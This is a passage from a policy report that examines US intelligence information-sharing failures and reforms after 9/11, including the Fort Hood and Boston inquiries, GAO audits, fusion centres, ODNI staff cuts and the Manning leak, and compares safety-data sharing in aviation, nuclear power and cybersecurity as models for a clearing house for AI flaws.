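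The San Diego office thought this assessment was thin. Its agent did not want to confront the Washington supervisor, so he had a Defense Department officer on his task force raise the matter with the officer in Washington. Washington offered to look again if San Diego had more information or wanted something specific done, but San Diego did not pursue it. Neither office took the dispute to FBI headquarters. The Webster Commission found that each office believed the other was responsible for Hasan, and that no written policy settled the question.

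San Diego had also considered sending a formal intelligence report to the Defense Department. But an officer there misread "Comm Officer" in Hasan's record as "communications officer" rather than "commissioned officer", and the agent did not send the report because he feared that Hasan might have access to it. An internal Army review later confirmed that the Army had not received the FBI's information about the threat, according to The Washington Times (2010).

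Defense Department employees knew about Hasan's messages, but his commanders did not. Lieberman and Collins found that the FBI and the Defense Department disagreed about whether officers on loan were the main channel for passing information back.

The Webster Commission criticised the FBI for having no formal rules on who is responsible for a request or how to settle disputes between offices. After the shooting, the FBI and the Defense Department had adopted a clearing-house procedure for telling the military about investigations of its members. The commission recommended similar procedures for police officers and other government employees. It also wanted FBI agents to lead any assessment of someone from an agency that had lent officers to the task force, because the Washington officer may have deferred too much to the Army. The commission also recommended software that groups messages by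 meaning. In one test it cited, six professional reviewers found 51 per cent of the relevant documents, while such software found more than 95 per cent.

Lieberman and Collins focused more on management. They wanted FBI headquarters to have firmer control over its field offices and to make better use of intelligence analysts. They also wanted the Defense Department to train its staff to recognise violent Islamist extremism.

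The inquiries differ on whether anyone could have prevented the attack. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs concluded that it could have been prevented, in *“Ticking Time Bomb” Fort Hood Massacre Could Have Been Prevented*. The Webster Commission declined to speculate, and found that searching the FBI's records would have revealed no sign of an imminent attack. The Washington supervisor said in hindsight that he would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen all the messages, but it is unclear what that would have found. The Senate report's case against the Army is stronger, because the Army could have disciplined or discharged Hasan for his conduct without knowing that he planned to kill anyone.

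### The Boston Marathon bombing

On 15 April 2013, Tamerlan Tsarnaev and his brother Dzhokhar set off two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people. In March 2011, Russia's security service, the FSB, had warned the FBI that Tamerlan followed radical Islam and was preparing to travel to Russia to join underground groups. The Boston task force interviewed him and his parents, found no link to terrorism and closed its assessment that June. In September the FSB sent much the same warning to the CIA, which passed it to the NCTC for watchlisting. When Tsarnaev flew to Russia in January 2012, a border security system alerted a customs officer on the Boston task force.

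The inspectors general of the intelligence community, the CIA, and the Justice and Homeland Security departments published their joint review in April 2014. They concluded that the agencies had generally shared information and followed procedures properly, but they could not establish whether the customs officer had told the FBI agent about the trip. They also found that the agent had not asked Tsarnaev or his parents about plans to travel to Russia, although such plans were a central part of the warning. The FBI had asked the FSB for more information but received no reply.

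The inspectors general recommended clearer rules for travel alerts about people whose cases the FBI has closed. They also asked the FBI to consider telling local police on its task forces when it assesses someone in their area. Neither change would have made the FSB answer the FBI's questions, since no American coordinating body had authority over the FSB.

### Counting the failures

Of the Senate committee's fourteen points about Flight 253, four are mainly failures to send, four are failures to search and five are failures to understand. The other concerns intelligence that the NSA could have collected but did not. Sorting them takes some judgement because several points involve more than one mistake. For example, the FBI analyst's faulty computer profile counts here as a failure to send, since the reports never reached her. None of the fourteen is mainly about responsibility, but the committee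 found overall that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking every terrorist threat.

The other inquiries did not number their findings the same way, so it is safer to count how many of the three attacks each failure appears in.

| Failure | Flight 253 | Fort Hood | Boston | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To send | The CIA circulated a key report too late | The FBI did not warn the Army | The FBI did not tell local police about its assessment | 3 |
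| To search | NCTC watchlisting staff did no research of their own | Washington did not check for further messages | The agent did not ask about the planned trip | 3 |
| To understand | Analysts did not link the father's warning to the plot | Washington mistook the messages for research | Not a main finding | 2 |
| To take responsibility | No agency tracked every threat | Each task force thought the other was in charge | Not a main finding | 2 |

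In every case someone failed to pass on information, but these failures did not matter equally. Better sharing would probably have made the most difference at Fort Hood, because the Army knew about Hasan's behaviour and the FBI knew about his messages. A clearing house could have combined what they knew without having authority over either agency. In the Flight 253 case, the NCTC already had the information, but nobody there was responsible for following up lesser threats. It is hard to say whether the Boston police would have learned anything useful about Tsarnaev that the FBI had missed.

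The cases also bear on the dispute between Posner and Zegart. Fort Hood supports Zegart's view that old habits would survive the reform, since the field offices still guarded their independence and avoided confronting each other. Flight 253 fits neither view well. The old agencies did pass on most of the information, and the published findings contain no accusation that the NCTC delayed a warning, as Posner feared a new layer would. The problem was that the NCTC had access to the information but did not treat finding the plot as its own job.

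### The limits of inquiries

An inquiry usually begins after a failure, so investigators have nothing to compare the failure with. Suppose analysts' searches were incomplete in half of all cases, and this never affected the outcome. Inquiries would still find an incomplete search before about half of all attacks. To learn whether incomplete searches make attacks more likely to succeed, investigators would also need to examine how analysts handled plots that the authorities stopped and suspects who turned out to be harmless. The table therefore shows which mistakes preceded these attacks, but not how dangerous each mistake usually is.

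Important reports are easier to pick out in hindsight. The Senate Intelligence Committee acknowledged that the reports about Abdulmutallab were among thousands of others, and that officials had considered other threats more pressing. The Intelligence Community Review Panel objected to the phrase "connect the dots" for this reason, and described the problem as finding faint signals in growing noise. It compared its work to an air crash investigation, which seldom shows that the whole industry is unsafe. Lieberman and Collins tried to limit the effect of hindsight by focusing on the information officials had readily available and the priority they gave it at the time.

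Some investigators also had a stake in the result. John Brennan, who led the White House review, was the President's adviser on homeland security and counterterrorism, and the review found that White House staff had themselves missed the gap in following up threats. He therefore had reason to prefer repairs to a reorganisation. Lieberman and Collins led the Senate committee that had written the 2004 reform, so they had reason to blame the way officials had used the new system rather than its design. These interests do not make the findings wrong, and both reports criticise bodies close to the investigators.

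Readers outside government can check only part of the evidence. Most of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 55-page report on Flight 253 is still secret, including many of its recommendations.

Inquiries may also underestimate the drawbacks of their remedies. A watchlist standard loose enough to include one more attacker also includes many harmless travellers, which is easy to overlook after an attack. The review panel warned about a surge in such false alarms. It also counted more than a hundred improvements that the agencies were already studying or making after the two 2009 attacks. Any new duty to check or report takes time from analysts who already have too much to read.

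### Claims about prevented attacks

Officials say the new system stopped many other attacks. The White House review refers to countless successful efforts to thwart plots and says the public will never know about many of them. Brennan said the agencies had done an outstanding job of disrupting plots in every other instance over the previous year, according to a transcript from American Rhetoric. The review names no plot that better sharing stopped, and Brennan's praise is too general to check.

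Lieberman and Collins count 43 plots by people radicalised largely within the United States between September 2001 and November 2010, and say that only two caused American casualties in the country. They credit the task forces with disrupting numerous plots. The figures are compatible with a system that usually works, but they do not show how the authorities discovered each plot or whether it would otherwise have succeeded. Nor did the agencies stop every plot that failed. In May 2010 Faisal Shahzad took a car bomb to Times Square in New York but failed to set it off.

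The number of recorded plots also rose sharply, from 21 in nearly eight years to 22 in the last eighteen months of the period. There may have been more plots, the authorities may have been finding more of them, or both. Crediting the reform with stopping a particular attack would require evidence that a warning passed through a channel the reform had created or improved, and that the recipient would not have acted without it.

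## Audits, staffing and leaks: the measured costs and gains of the reform

Auditors have examined how the reformed system ran from year to year, not just the few failures that inquiries cover. The fullest record comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress and followed the sharing of terrorism information for more than a decade.

### Twelve years on the high-risk list

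Since the early 1990s GAO has listed government operations that are especially open to fraud, waste or mismanagement, or that need an overhaul. It added terrorism-related information sharing to the list in January 2005, a month after Bush signed the reform. GAO's *Establishing Effective Mechanisms for Sharing and Managing Terrorism-Related Information* explains that the government had serious trouble analysing key information and getting it to federal, state and local partners in time and in a useful form.

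In 2011, seven years after the 2004 Act created the Information Sharing Environment, GAO found that it was still not fully working. Officials had not decided what the finished system should do or estimated what it would cost. Some agencies had not fully listed the information they held that might relate to terrorism.

GAO removes an item from its high-risk list when the agencies responsible meet five criteria. Dodaro, the head of GAO, told the Senate that the agencies had met all five (*High-Risk Series*, 2017).

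| Criterion | What the agencies had done by 2017 |
|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | The programme manager had set out the government's priorities for sharing |
| Capacity | Departments had put resources into sharing, including better technology |
| Action plan | Agencies had broadly agreed on a plan, issued in 2013, with 16 priority objectives |
| Monitoring | They had developed measures for particular channels |
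| Demonstrated progress | They had completed 13 of the 16 objectives |

Terrorism information sharing was the only one of the 32 areas on the previous list that GAO removed entirely, and no other area had met more than three of the criteria. Among the practical improvements, the programme manager had helped to connect incompatible systems for tracking activity at sea, and agencies had linked separate law enforcement databases.

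However, the criteria mostly test whether the government is managing a problem competently, and an agency can meet them without showing that anyone made a better decision. In 2011 GAO had asked for measures of how the new capabilities affected sharing and security. GAO's *Terrorism-Related Information Sharing* lists nine actions that later settled its concerns. Most involve plans, budgets, technology or agreement among the agencies. For one of them, the government only had to have measures of how far sharing had improved, or be "more fully developing" them. The removal is therefore good evidence that agencies had built and were using channels, but much weaker evidence that the channels had prevented harm.

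Dodaro warned that some risk remained and that the programme manager, whose job was to assess the whole system, had to keep working on it. The post fell vacant later that year. When GAO returned to the subject in 2023, it found that agencies still shared information in many ways. But there had been no programme manager since 2017 to assess the projects agencies had started, and GAO could not tell whether those projects were meeting the national strategy's objectives, MeriTalk reported. GAO's *Counterterrorism* advised Congress to make clear that the President had full legal authority to fill the post.

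A month after GAO removed the item, the inspectors general of the intelligence community and of the Justice and Homeland Security departments jointly published *Review of Domestic Sharing of Counterterrorism Information* (2017), which made 23 recommendations. One problem was that federal agencies had different requirements for the security clearances they sponsored for state and local officials, so a clearance did not always get an official into the systems or buildings where the information was.

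The inspectors general also checked attendance at executive board meetings of the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, the FBI-led teams that had handled the warnings about Hasan and Tsarnaev. Of the 133 agencies represented on the boards, 39 per cent missed at least half of the meetings, according to The Washington Times. The FBI said it would encourage better attendance. Attendance is a crude measure, since an agency can skip a meeting and still send its reports, but the absences suggest that these agencies did not find the boards worth their time or could not spare anyone.

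The inspectors general and the DNI's officials also disagreed about the regions that the DNI's local representatives cover. The officials objected to shrinking the regions because this could duplicate intelligence gathering and raise travel costs.

### Fusion centres

In 2003 states began to set up fusion centres, offices where police and other public agencies pool information about threats. Federal grants pay for much of their work. The centres are supposed to pass national intelligence to local police, and to analyse and report to Washington suspicious activity that the police notice.

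In October 2012 a Senate subcommittee published the results of a two-year investigation, signed by a Democrat, Carl Levin, and a Republican, Tom Coburn. The subcommittee concluded that the centres had "not produced useful intelligence to support federal counterterrorism efforts", as Government Executive (2012) reported. Some of the centres' reports repeated material already public, and most had nothing to do with terrorism. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012) reports that the subcommittee also thought the centres had threatened civil liberties. One centre had reported on a Muslim community group's recommended books, and others had covered talks to Muslim groups about parenting.

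The subcommittee reviewed about a year of reports, more than 600 in total, according to Security Magazine. The Department of Homeland Security never published 188 of the 610, nearly a third, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules that protect Americans' privacy. The centres appear to have wasted effort on reports that nobody could use, but the department's reviewers also stopped many of those reports before they reached other agencies. Without the reviewers, more reports would have been shared, but analysts would have had more to ignore.

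The department did not know what the centres had cost. Its estimates of federal spending since 2003 ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion, and state and local governments had spent more. The programme might look like a cheap experiment that needed better management if the lower figure was right, but it would need much stronger results to justify the higher one.

The department called the investigation outdated and inaccurate, and said it concentrated on what the centres produced while ignoring what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. The department had also credited the centres with helping to uncover a plot to bomb the New York subway in 2009. According to Dansky (2012), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, the subcommittee's parent committee denounced the report and praised the centres' role in "many recent terrorism cases". PolitiFact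 considered the objections while checking a presidential promise to increase intelligence sharing. It gave weight to the subcommittee's long bipartisan investigation, but thought the objections ruled out sweeping conclusions. It decided that the government had increased sharing as promised, but that there were serious questions about whether the sharing was effective.

The department's best point is about local governments. A sample of reports sent to Washington cannot show whether a police officer in Ohio learned something useful from a briefing sent by Washington. But this does not answer the criticism of the reports, which were supposed to be half of the centres' work. The subway claim would be more convincing if the department showed what a centre had contributed.

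Later audits suggest that the funding arrangements did little to help. GAO reported in 2013 that agencies collected information on the results of fusion centres and similar bodies but did not always use it to decide what to fund. They might instead consider the local threat level or follow rules set by law. The 2017 joint review found that unpredictable federal support led centres to concentrate on staying open rather than improving. A sharing body that must compete for its grant every year has good reason to produce reports, because it can count them in its next application.

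### Other explanations for a safer country

The strongest argument for the reform may be that the United States has not suffered another attack like those of 2001. WYSO's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026) reports that by most accounts the country is safer. Steven Cash, who worked at the CIA, the Senate Intelligence Committee and the Department of Homeland Security, says the agencies have made important advances, particularly in sharing information, though he calls the process imperfect.

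However, other changes in the same period could each have made an attack less likely, even if the agencies had shared no more information than before. Military and intelligence budgets rose sharply, and the new Department of Homeland Security grew to a quarter of a million employees. The CIA learned to track individual terrorists with drones, more computing power and better data, and the United States killed Osama bin Laden in 2011.

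Major attacks are also too rare for their absence to be strong evidence that the reform works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the country would suffer one major attack every ten years on average without the reform, and that the reform halves this rate. If attacks occur independently, the chance of twenty years without one is about 14 per cent (*e*⁻²) without the reform and about 37 per cent (*e*⁻¹) with it. Twenty years without an attack are therefore only 2.7 times as likely if the reform halves the rate, and the ratio would be the same if drones had halved it and the reform had done nothing.

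GAO, the inspectors general and the Senate subcommittee examined how agencies ran the system. Their audits cannot isolate the reform's effect because they do not compare the system with a similar one that was not reformed. Such a comparison is difficult because the 2004 Act applied to all the intelligence agencies at once. Fusion centres would be easier to study, because states opened them at different times. A researcher could measure how long tips from local police took to reach the FBI, and see whether the delay fell more in states that had just opened a centre than in states that had not. Delays happen every day, so they would provide far more data than attacks do. The researcher would still need to account for the fact that the states most worried about terrorism may have opened their centres first and been improving in other ways.

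### The size of the Director's office

Cash recalls that the DNI's office was originally meant to be very small. When President Donald Trump's second term began in January 2025, the office, known as ODNI, had about 2,000 employees. Many Republicans and some former intelligence officials say it had grown far beyond what Congress intended.

The total overstates how many people were employed only to coordinate others. ODNI's largest part is the NCTC, which does its own analysis of terrorism intelligence. Former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the centre had more than 1,000 personnel at its peak. Much of ODNI's workforce is also on loan from the CIA and other agencies. These loans make ODNI bigger without adding to the government's total staff, although the lending agencies lose those employees' time.

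The cost is harder to track than the staffing, because the government publishes the total budget for national intelligence but not each agency's share. In August 2025 the DNI, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a restructuring called "ODNI 2.0", which ODNI (2025) said would cut the office by over 40 per cent by the end of September and save more than $700 million a year. That saving would be less than 1 per cent of the intelligence agencies' total budget, which exceeded $100 billion.

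Officials gave different figures for the same cut. A senior official told CBS News that ODNI had already shrunk to about 1,500 staff and planned to go down to about 1,300. From 2,000, that is a fall of 35 per cent, the figure Defense One (2025) also gave. ODNI's fact sheet put the cut at nearly 50 per cent.

The savings are also difficult to reconcile with the number of posts. If cutting 700 posts saved $700 million a year, each post would have cost $1 million, far more than an official earns, so most of any saving must have come from contracts and programmes. The fact sheet attributes $86 million a year to four changes. ODNI would shrink or refocus its three centres for foreign influence, cyber threats, and weapons proliferation and biological security, and merge the National Intelligence University into the National Defense University. The university merger would save the most, $40 million,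 but even this may partly be a transfer, because the Defense Department would have to pay for any teaching that continued.

Gabbard left in June 2026, and Trump made Bill Pulte, a federal mortgage regulator with no national security experience, acting director. About 200 people had left since 1 June, according to administration data given to Congress and reported in The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. On 28 July, Pulte announced a fifth and "near final" round of cuts amounting to 30 per cent, but did not say how many people it affected (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

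| Date | Approximate staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2,000 | Senior ODNI official |
| August 2025 | 1,500 | Senior ODNI official |
| Planned under ODNI 2.0 | 1,300 | Senior ODNI official |
| July 2026, before the fifth round | Slightly over 1,000 | Congressional aides |
| After the fifth round | 700 to 900 | Estimate from the announced 30 per cent |

The last row is a range because it is unclear what Pulte was counting. The office would have a little over 700 people if he meant 30 per cent of those who remained in July, or nearly 900 if he included the 200 who had already gone. The actual number is classified, as The Record points out, and may have changed since.

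The simplest argument for the cuts is that some staff had no useful work. In June Pulte fired six ODNI employees and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them. A source told CBS News that they had no tasks or outdated ones (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*). Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, has long wanted to shrink or abolish the office.

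John Sipher, who once ran the CIA's Moscow station, wants to dismantle ODNI. He calls it bloated, and he also argues that an office meant to stop intelligence from fragmenting has become another place from which politicians can distort it. Each added layer gives a president one more official to appoint, in this case one who stands above all the agencies. But abolishing the office would not remove the danger, since the president also appoints the head of the CIA.

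The case against the cuts is mainly about which people left. The NCTC was largely unaffected, but the administration severely weakened the National Intelligence Council, which combines the agencies' views on major subjects. About 20 of its people left or lost their posts, including senior officers responsible for Russia, China and Europe. Removing the experts who pool the agencies' views saves little money and takes away one of the clearest reasons for having a coordinating body.

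Julia Curlee, who directed intelligence programmes in Trump's White House and later resigned from the CIA, said the administration had no vision for ODNI beyond making it smaller. She and Michael Feinberg argue in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (2026) that the office has become less effective, less rigorous and less politically neutral, and that this harms national security. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the agencies were terrified of showing information to Pulte. If he was right, the choice of director was itself discouraging agencies from sharing information.

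Before Pulte arrived, ODNI and the CIA were already in conflict over a task force that Gabbard had set up to remove political bias from intelligence. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director* reports that collaboration between them had broken down, particularly on analysis, and that the CIA had stopped contributing to some of the council's assessments. The DNI's formal powers over the CIA had not changed, and they did not prevent this. The episode supports McKee's doubt that anyone can build a neutral headquarters, because an agency that suspects the centre has its own agenda can cooperate less without openly refusing an order.

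The cuts are a poor test of whether a smaller coordinating office would work as well. The office lost staff, experienced leaders and the CIA's trust within eighteen months, and any of these losses could cause a later failure. A fair test would have kept the leadership stable and removed the least useful posts first.

Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, became DNI on 3 August 2026 (ODNI, *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence*, 2026). The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, citing The New York Times, reports that he wants to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies. He has fired and reassigned officials, restricted executive travel, removed a team that Gabbard had created to declassify old files, and cancelled plans for a private dining room and a firing range. These decisions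 reverse some of what his predecessors did but do not restore the office to its former size.

### The leak of the diplomatic cables

After the 2001 attacks, the State Department shared many of its diplomatic cables with other agencies through a database called Net-Centric Diplomacy. People could reach it from the Defense Department's network for information classified up to "secret". This was close to the cross-agency search that the 9/11 Commission had recommended.

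Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had access to the network. Manning's job concerned local threats, but the database also contained cables from embassies all over the world. In the spring of 2010 Manning copied more than 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes secret documents, which began releasing them that November. The system checked whether a person could use the network, not whether they needed a particular cable, so Manning did not have to break into the database, and no one noticed the downloading.

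The safeguards the Commission had proposed were only partly in place. It had wanted the network to record who looked at what, but such a record prevents a leak only if someone checks it in time. The State Department had also given up much of its control by relying on the Defense Department to decide who could use the network.

The State Department responded by disconnecting the database from that network. The department still sent cables to other agencies by different routes, but soldiers and analysts who had used the database for legitimate work could no longer search it from the same computers. The Defense Department stopped most of its classified computers from copying files onto discs and memory sticks.

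In October 2011 President Barack Obama issued Executive Order 13587 to protect classified information while continuing to share it. The order made the head of each agency responsible for both, and required each agency to have a programme for detecting insiders who misuse their access. It put the Attorney General and the DNI in charge of a task force on insider threats. A new office under the programme manager of the Information Sharing Environment was to help coordinate sharing and protection, so the vacancy after 2017 affected both. The order did not stop Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, from taking a large number of secret documents less than two years later.

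When enough people have access to a database, a leak becomes likely even if each person is very unlikely to cause one. Suppose 100,000 people can read a database, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that somebody leaks it within ten years is about 63 per cent. Better vetting can reduce each person's risk, but it would have to be extraordinarily good to make a leak unlikely.

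The amount one person can take is easier to control than the chance of a leak. If the system had stopped each reader after 100 cables until a supervisor approved more, the chance of a leak might have been much the same, but Manning would have had 100 cables instead of 250,000. Few analysts need more than that in a day, and the limit would not have kept any of them from finding the cable they needed. A clearing house for AI flaws could similarly limit how many full reports a developer's security team opens in a day.

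## Sharing bodies in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity

Intelligence reform involved agencies that all work for one government. Bodies that connect separate firms in other industries may be a better guide to how AI companies would behave, because AI companies are private rivals.

### How AI companies differ from intelligence agencies

The Director of National Intelligence or the President can settle a dispute between the CIA and the FBI, but OpenAI and Google have no common superior. Congress can also order agencies to share information, and it can cut their budgets if they refuse. It could pass a law requiring AI companies to share safety findings, but the law would have to include penalties, and the companies could challenge it in court.

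An agency that shares a report may expose a source or lose some prestige, but it won't lose customers. An AI company may lose sales if it tells a rival about its model's weaknesses, and describing a new capability reveals part of its product plan.

For AI evaluators, the most important difference from intelligence agencies is who controls the evidence. The CIA did not need al Qaeda's permission to study it, but AI evaluators usually need permission from the developer. A body that coordinates intelligence agencies therefore starts with information the agencies have already collected, while one that coordinates AI evaluators often has to persuade the company being evaluated to provide it. Airlines, nuclear operators and hacked companies are more like AI developers, because they also hold most of the evidence about their own failures.

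### Airline data in the hands of a third party

In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, and the industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. The FAA's *Report on Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing* (2020) explains how it works.

Airlines mainly contribute flight data from recorders on their aircraft and reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots and other staff. They send both to MITRE, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA but has no power to punish anyone. MITRE removes identifying details such as the aircraft's tail number and can then merge the data with radar tracks, weather and reports from air traffic controllers. An analyst can compare what a crew reported with what the aircraft did without knowing which airline it belonged to.

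A team from government and industry looks for problems that affect many operators. If it finds one, a joint government-industry board decides whether to authorise a deeper study. The results go to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body that develops voluntary safety measures. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, approving a measure commits the FAA and the airlines to spend resources on it, such as by changing pilot training or upgrading aircraft. ASIAS then tracks the same hazard to see whether the measure worked. Few of the sharing systems in US intelligence checked in this way whether a warning led to an improvement.

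The airlines agreed to share their data only after MITRE and its partners had settled how to protect it. The programme's rules permit using the data only to find and reduce safety problems that go beyond one company, and not to punish an airline or its staff. In return for sharing, each airline can compare its record with an anonymous industry average, which it could not calculate alone. The NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, tells small operators that they may not fly enough to see their risks clearly without pooled data.

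According to MITRE, four airlines agreed to share data at the start and 46 now do, covering over 99 per cent of US airline operations. By 2020 the programme had access to 500,000 safety reports and more than 31 million flight records, up from fewer than one million flight records in 2007. Participation is much lower among smaller operators. FAA (2022) found that 62 air carriers, or 66 per cent, ran the kind of programme through which staff report hazards, and only 33 ran one that analyses flight recordings. The big airlines fly most of the passengers, so a body can cover nearly all flights while missing many companies, and those companies may also be the least able to afford a safety department.

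FAA inspectors have had only limited access to the data that airlines share, because airlines would be less willing to contribute if inspectors could use their reports against them. An AI clearing house that promised developers the same protection would get more information from them, but a regulator could not easily use that information to stop a dangerous release.

It is hard to say how many accidents ASIAS has prevented. The FAA quotes a United Airlines executive as saying that the safety team had for the first time approved measures against a widespread risk that had not yet caused a fatal accident. This is good evidence that pooled data changed a decision, but weaker evidence that it saved lives, because flying had become much safer before the programme existed. The risk of dying on a US airline flight fell by an estimated 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, helped by better cockpit warning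 systems and by safety measures based on past accidents. MITRE says that government and industry wanted the new programme partly because accidents had become too rare for them to learn much from.

Having the data also does not guarantee that anyone will act. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators later found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in just over three years. The records existed before the crash, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

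### Peer review of nuclear plants

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They realised in time what had happened. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake could be serious elsewhere, but the warning did not reach the operators of a similar reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a valve stuck open there, the operators made much the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

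Later that year the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It collects fault reports from all the plants, works out which faults matter to other plants and sends out the lessons. It also inspects each plant about every two years. A team of its own staff and experts on loan from other companies spends roughly two weeks watching how people run the control room, carry out repairs and respond to simulated emergencies. The team discusses its findings with the managers, and the institute grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

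The public does not see the grade, but the chief executives of the other companies learn it at a private meeting, which gives the head of a badly run plant a strong reason to improve. The plants' owners also face financial pressure because their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires membership of the institute and considers its grades when setting premiums. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the institute.

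Nuclear plant owners have an unusually strong common interest. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. Most electricity companies also had local monopolies in 1979, so showing a visitor from another state how they ran their reactors did not help a competitor. AI developers may also fear being blamed for each other's accidents, but they compete for the same customers.

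Peer pressure had limits even in this industry. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the institute criticised management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's chairman and president soon left. The letter worked partly because the regulator's shutdown was already costing the owner a lot of money.

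The plants improved greatly after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year around 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. Over the same period, the plants' output rose from less than 60 per cent of what they could have produced at full power to nearly 90 per cent. The institute probably deserves some credit, since it tracked these measures and pressed the companies on them. But the regulator also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and in the 1990s several states opened their electricity markets to competition, which made every lost day more expensive. All US plants joined the institute at about the same time, so there is no group of non-members to compare them with.

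Peer reviewers can also miss a serious fault. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant whose near miss had gone unheeded in 1977, found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held back the pressure. The damage had grown for years while both the institute and the regulator inspected the plant.

### Cyber threat sharing

In 1998 the White House encouraged industries such as banking and electricity to set up centres for exchanging warnings about attacks. Financial companies opened theirs in 1999. A bank that detects an intrusion can tell the centre which addresses the hackers used, and the centre can warn other banks without naming the victim. Members of some centres pay for the service, which suggests they find it useful but doesn't show how many attacks the warnings stop.

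The federal government added a faster system, Automated Indicator Sharing, in 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes how it works. A company or agency signs an agreement and connects a server to its security equipment. When a participant submits an "indicator", such as the address of a malicious website, the system sends it to the other participants' machines, which can block the site without waiting for a person to read a report. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs the system and charges nothing.

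The department's inspector general (DHS OIG) has repeatedly examined CISA's threat-sharing service. According to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, a 2024 audit found that the number of indicators fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. Much of the fall came from one federal partner that stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns about moving its data into the system. The agency also stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without explanation, and one major organisation learned of the service only through its own research.

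The next audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), has figures for later years.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The recovery in 2024 is misleading because a single cybersecurity company, which joined that March, supplied more than eight million of the indicators. All the other participants together contributed at most about 2.3 million. If that company leaves, the total could collapse again, as it did in 2022. The system costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

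Participants who spoke to the auditors called the system useful. However, only ten of the 135 organisations the auditors asked for views replied, and none of the ten was a federal agency. Organisations that had lost interest were probably less likely to reply.

The quality of the indicators was a problem even when participation was high. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress on quality in 2019 and 2020, just as the volume was reaching its peak. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines the work of seven inspectors general, concludes that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024 but lists many complaints. The Commerce Department said many indicators arrived without enough context for recipients to tell whether they were still relevant. The Treasury's security centre reported that information from the cybersecurity agency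 came weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The centre had chosen not to connect to the federal system and got the indicators through a commercial service. The Energy Department said companies were tired of receiving so many indicators. The cybersecurity agency now scores each indicator so that participants can filter out the weak ones.

Sending more messages can worsen these problems of timing and understanding. The inspectors general did not measure how many attacks the system had stopped. Prosecutors who review hacking cases could not recall using information shared under the Act as evidence in court, but this is a poor test of a system designed to block attacks.

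### The law behind cyber sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share cyber threat information according to its rules. Others cannot sue them for sharing it, the exchange does not break competition law, and the public cannot obtain the information through requests to the government. Companies must first remove personal details unrelated to the threat, and recent audits found no violations of this rule.

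The Act's ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown, and on 12 November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It lapsed again for a few days until President Trump signed another renewal on 3 February, which applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A company deciding in October 2025 whether to report an attack could not have known that the Act's protection would be restored retroactively.

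In September 2026 Congress passed another stopgap, which extended the Act's protections to 11 December. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that industry groups had pressed for it partly because the government's new AI cybersecurity clearinghouse depends on the Act. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that a defence bill passed by the House would renew the Act through 2035. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process for a spending package that might carry the defence bill, but negotiators had not released its text, according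 to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026).

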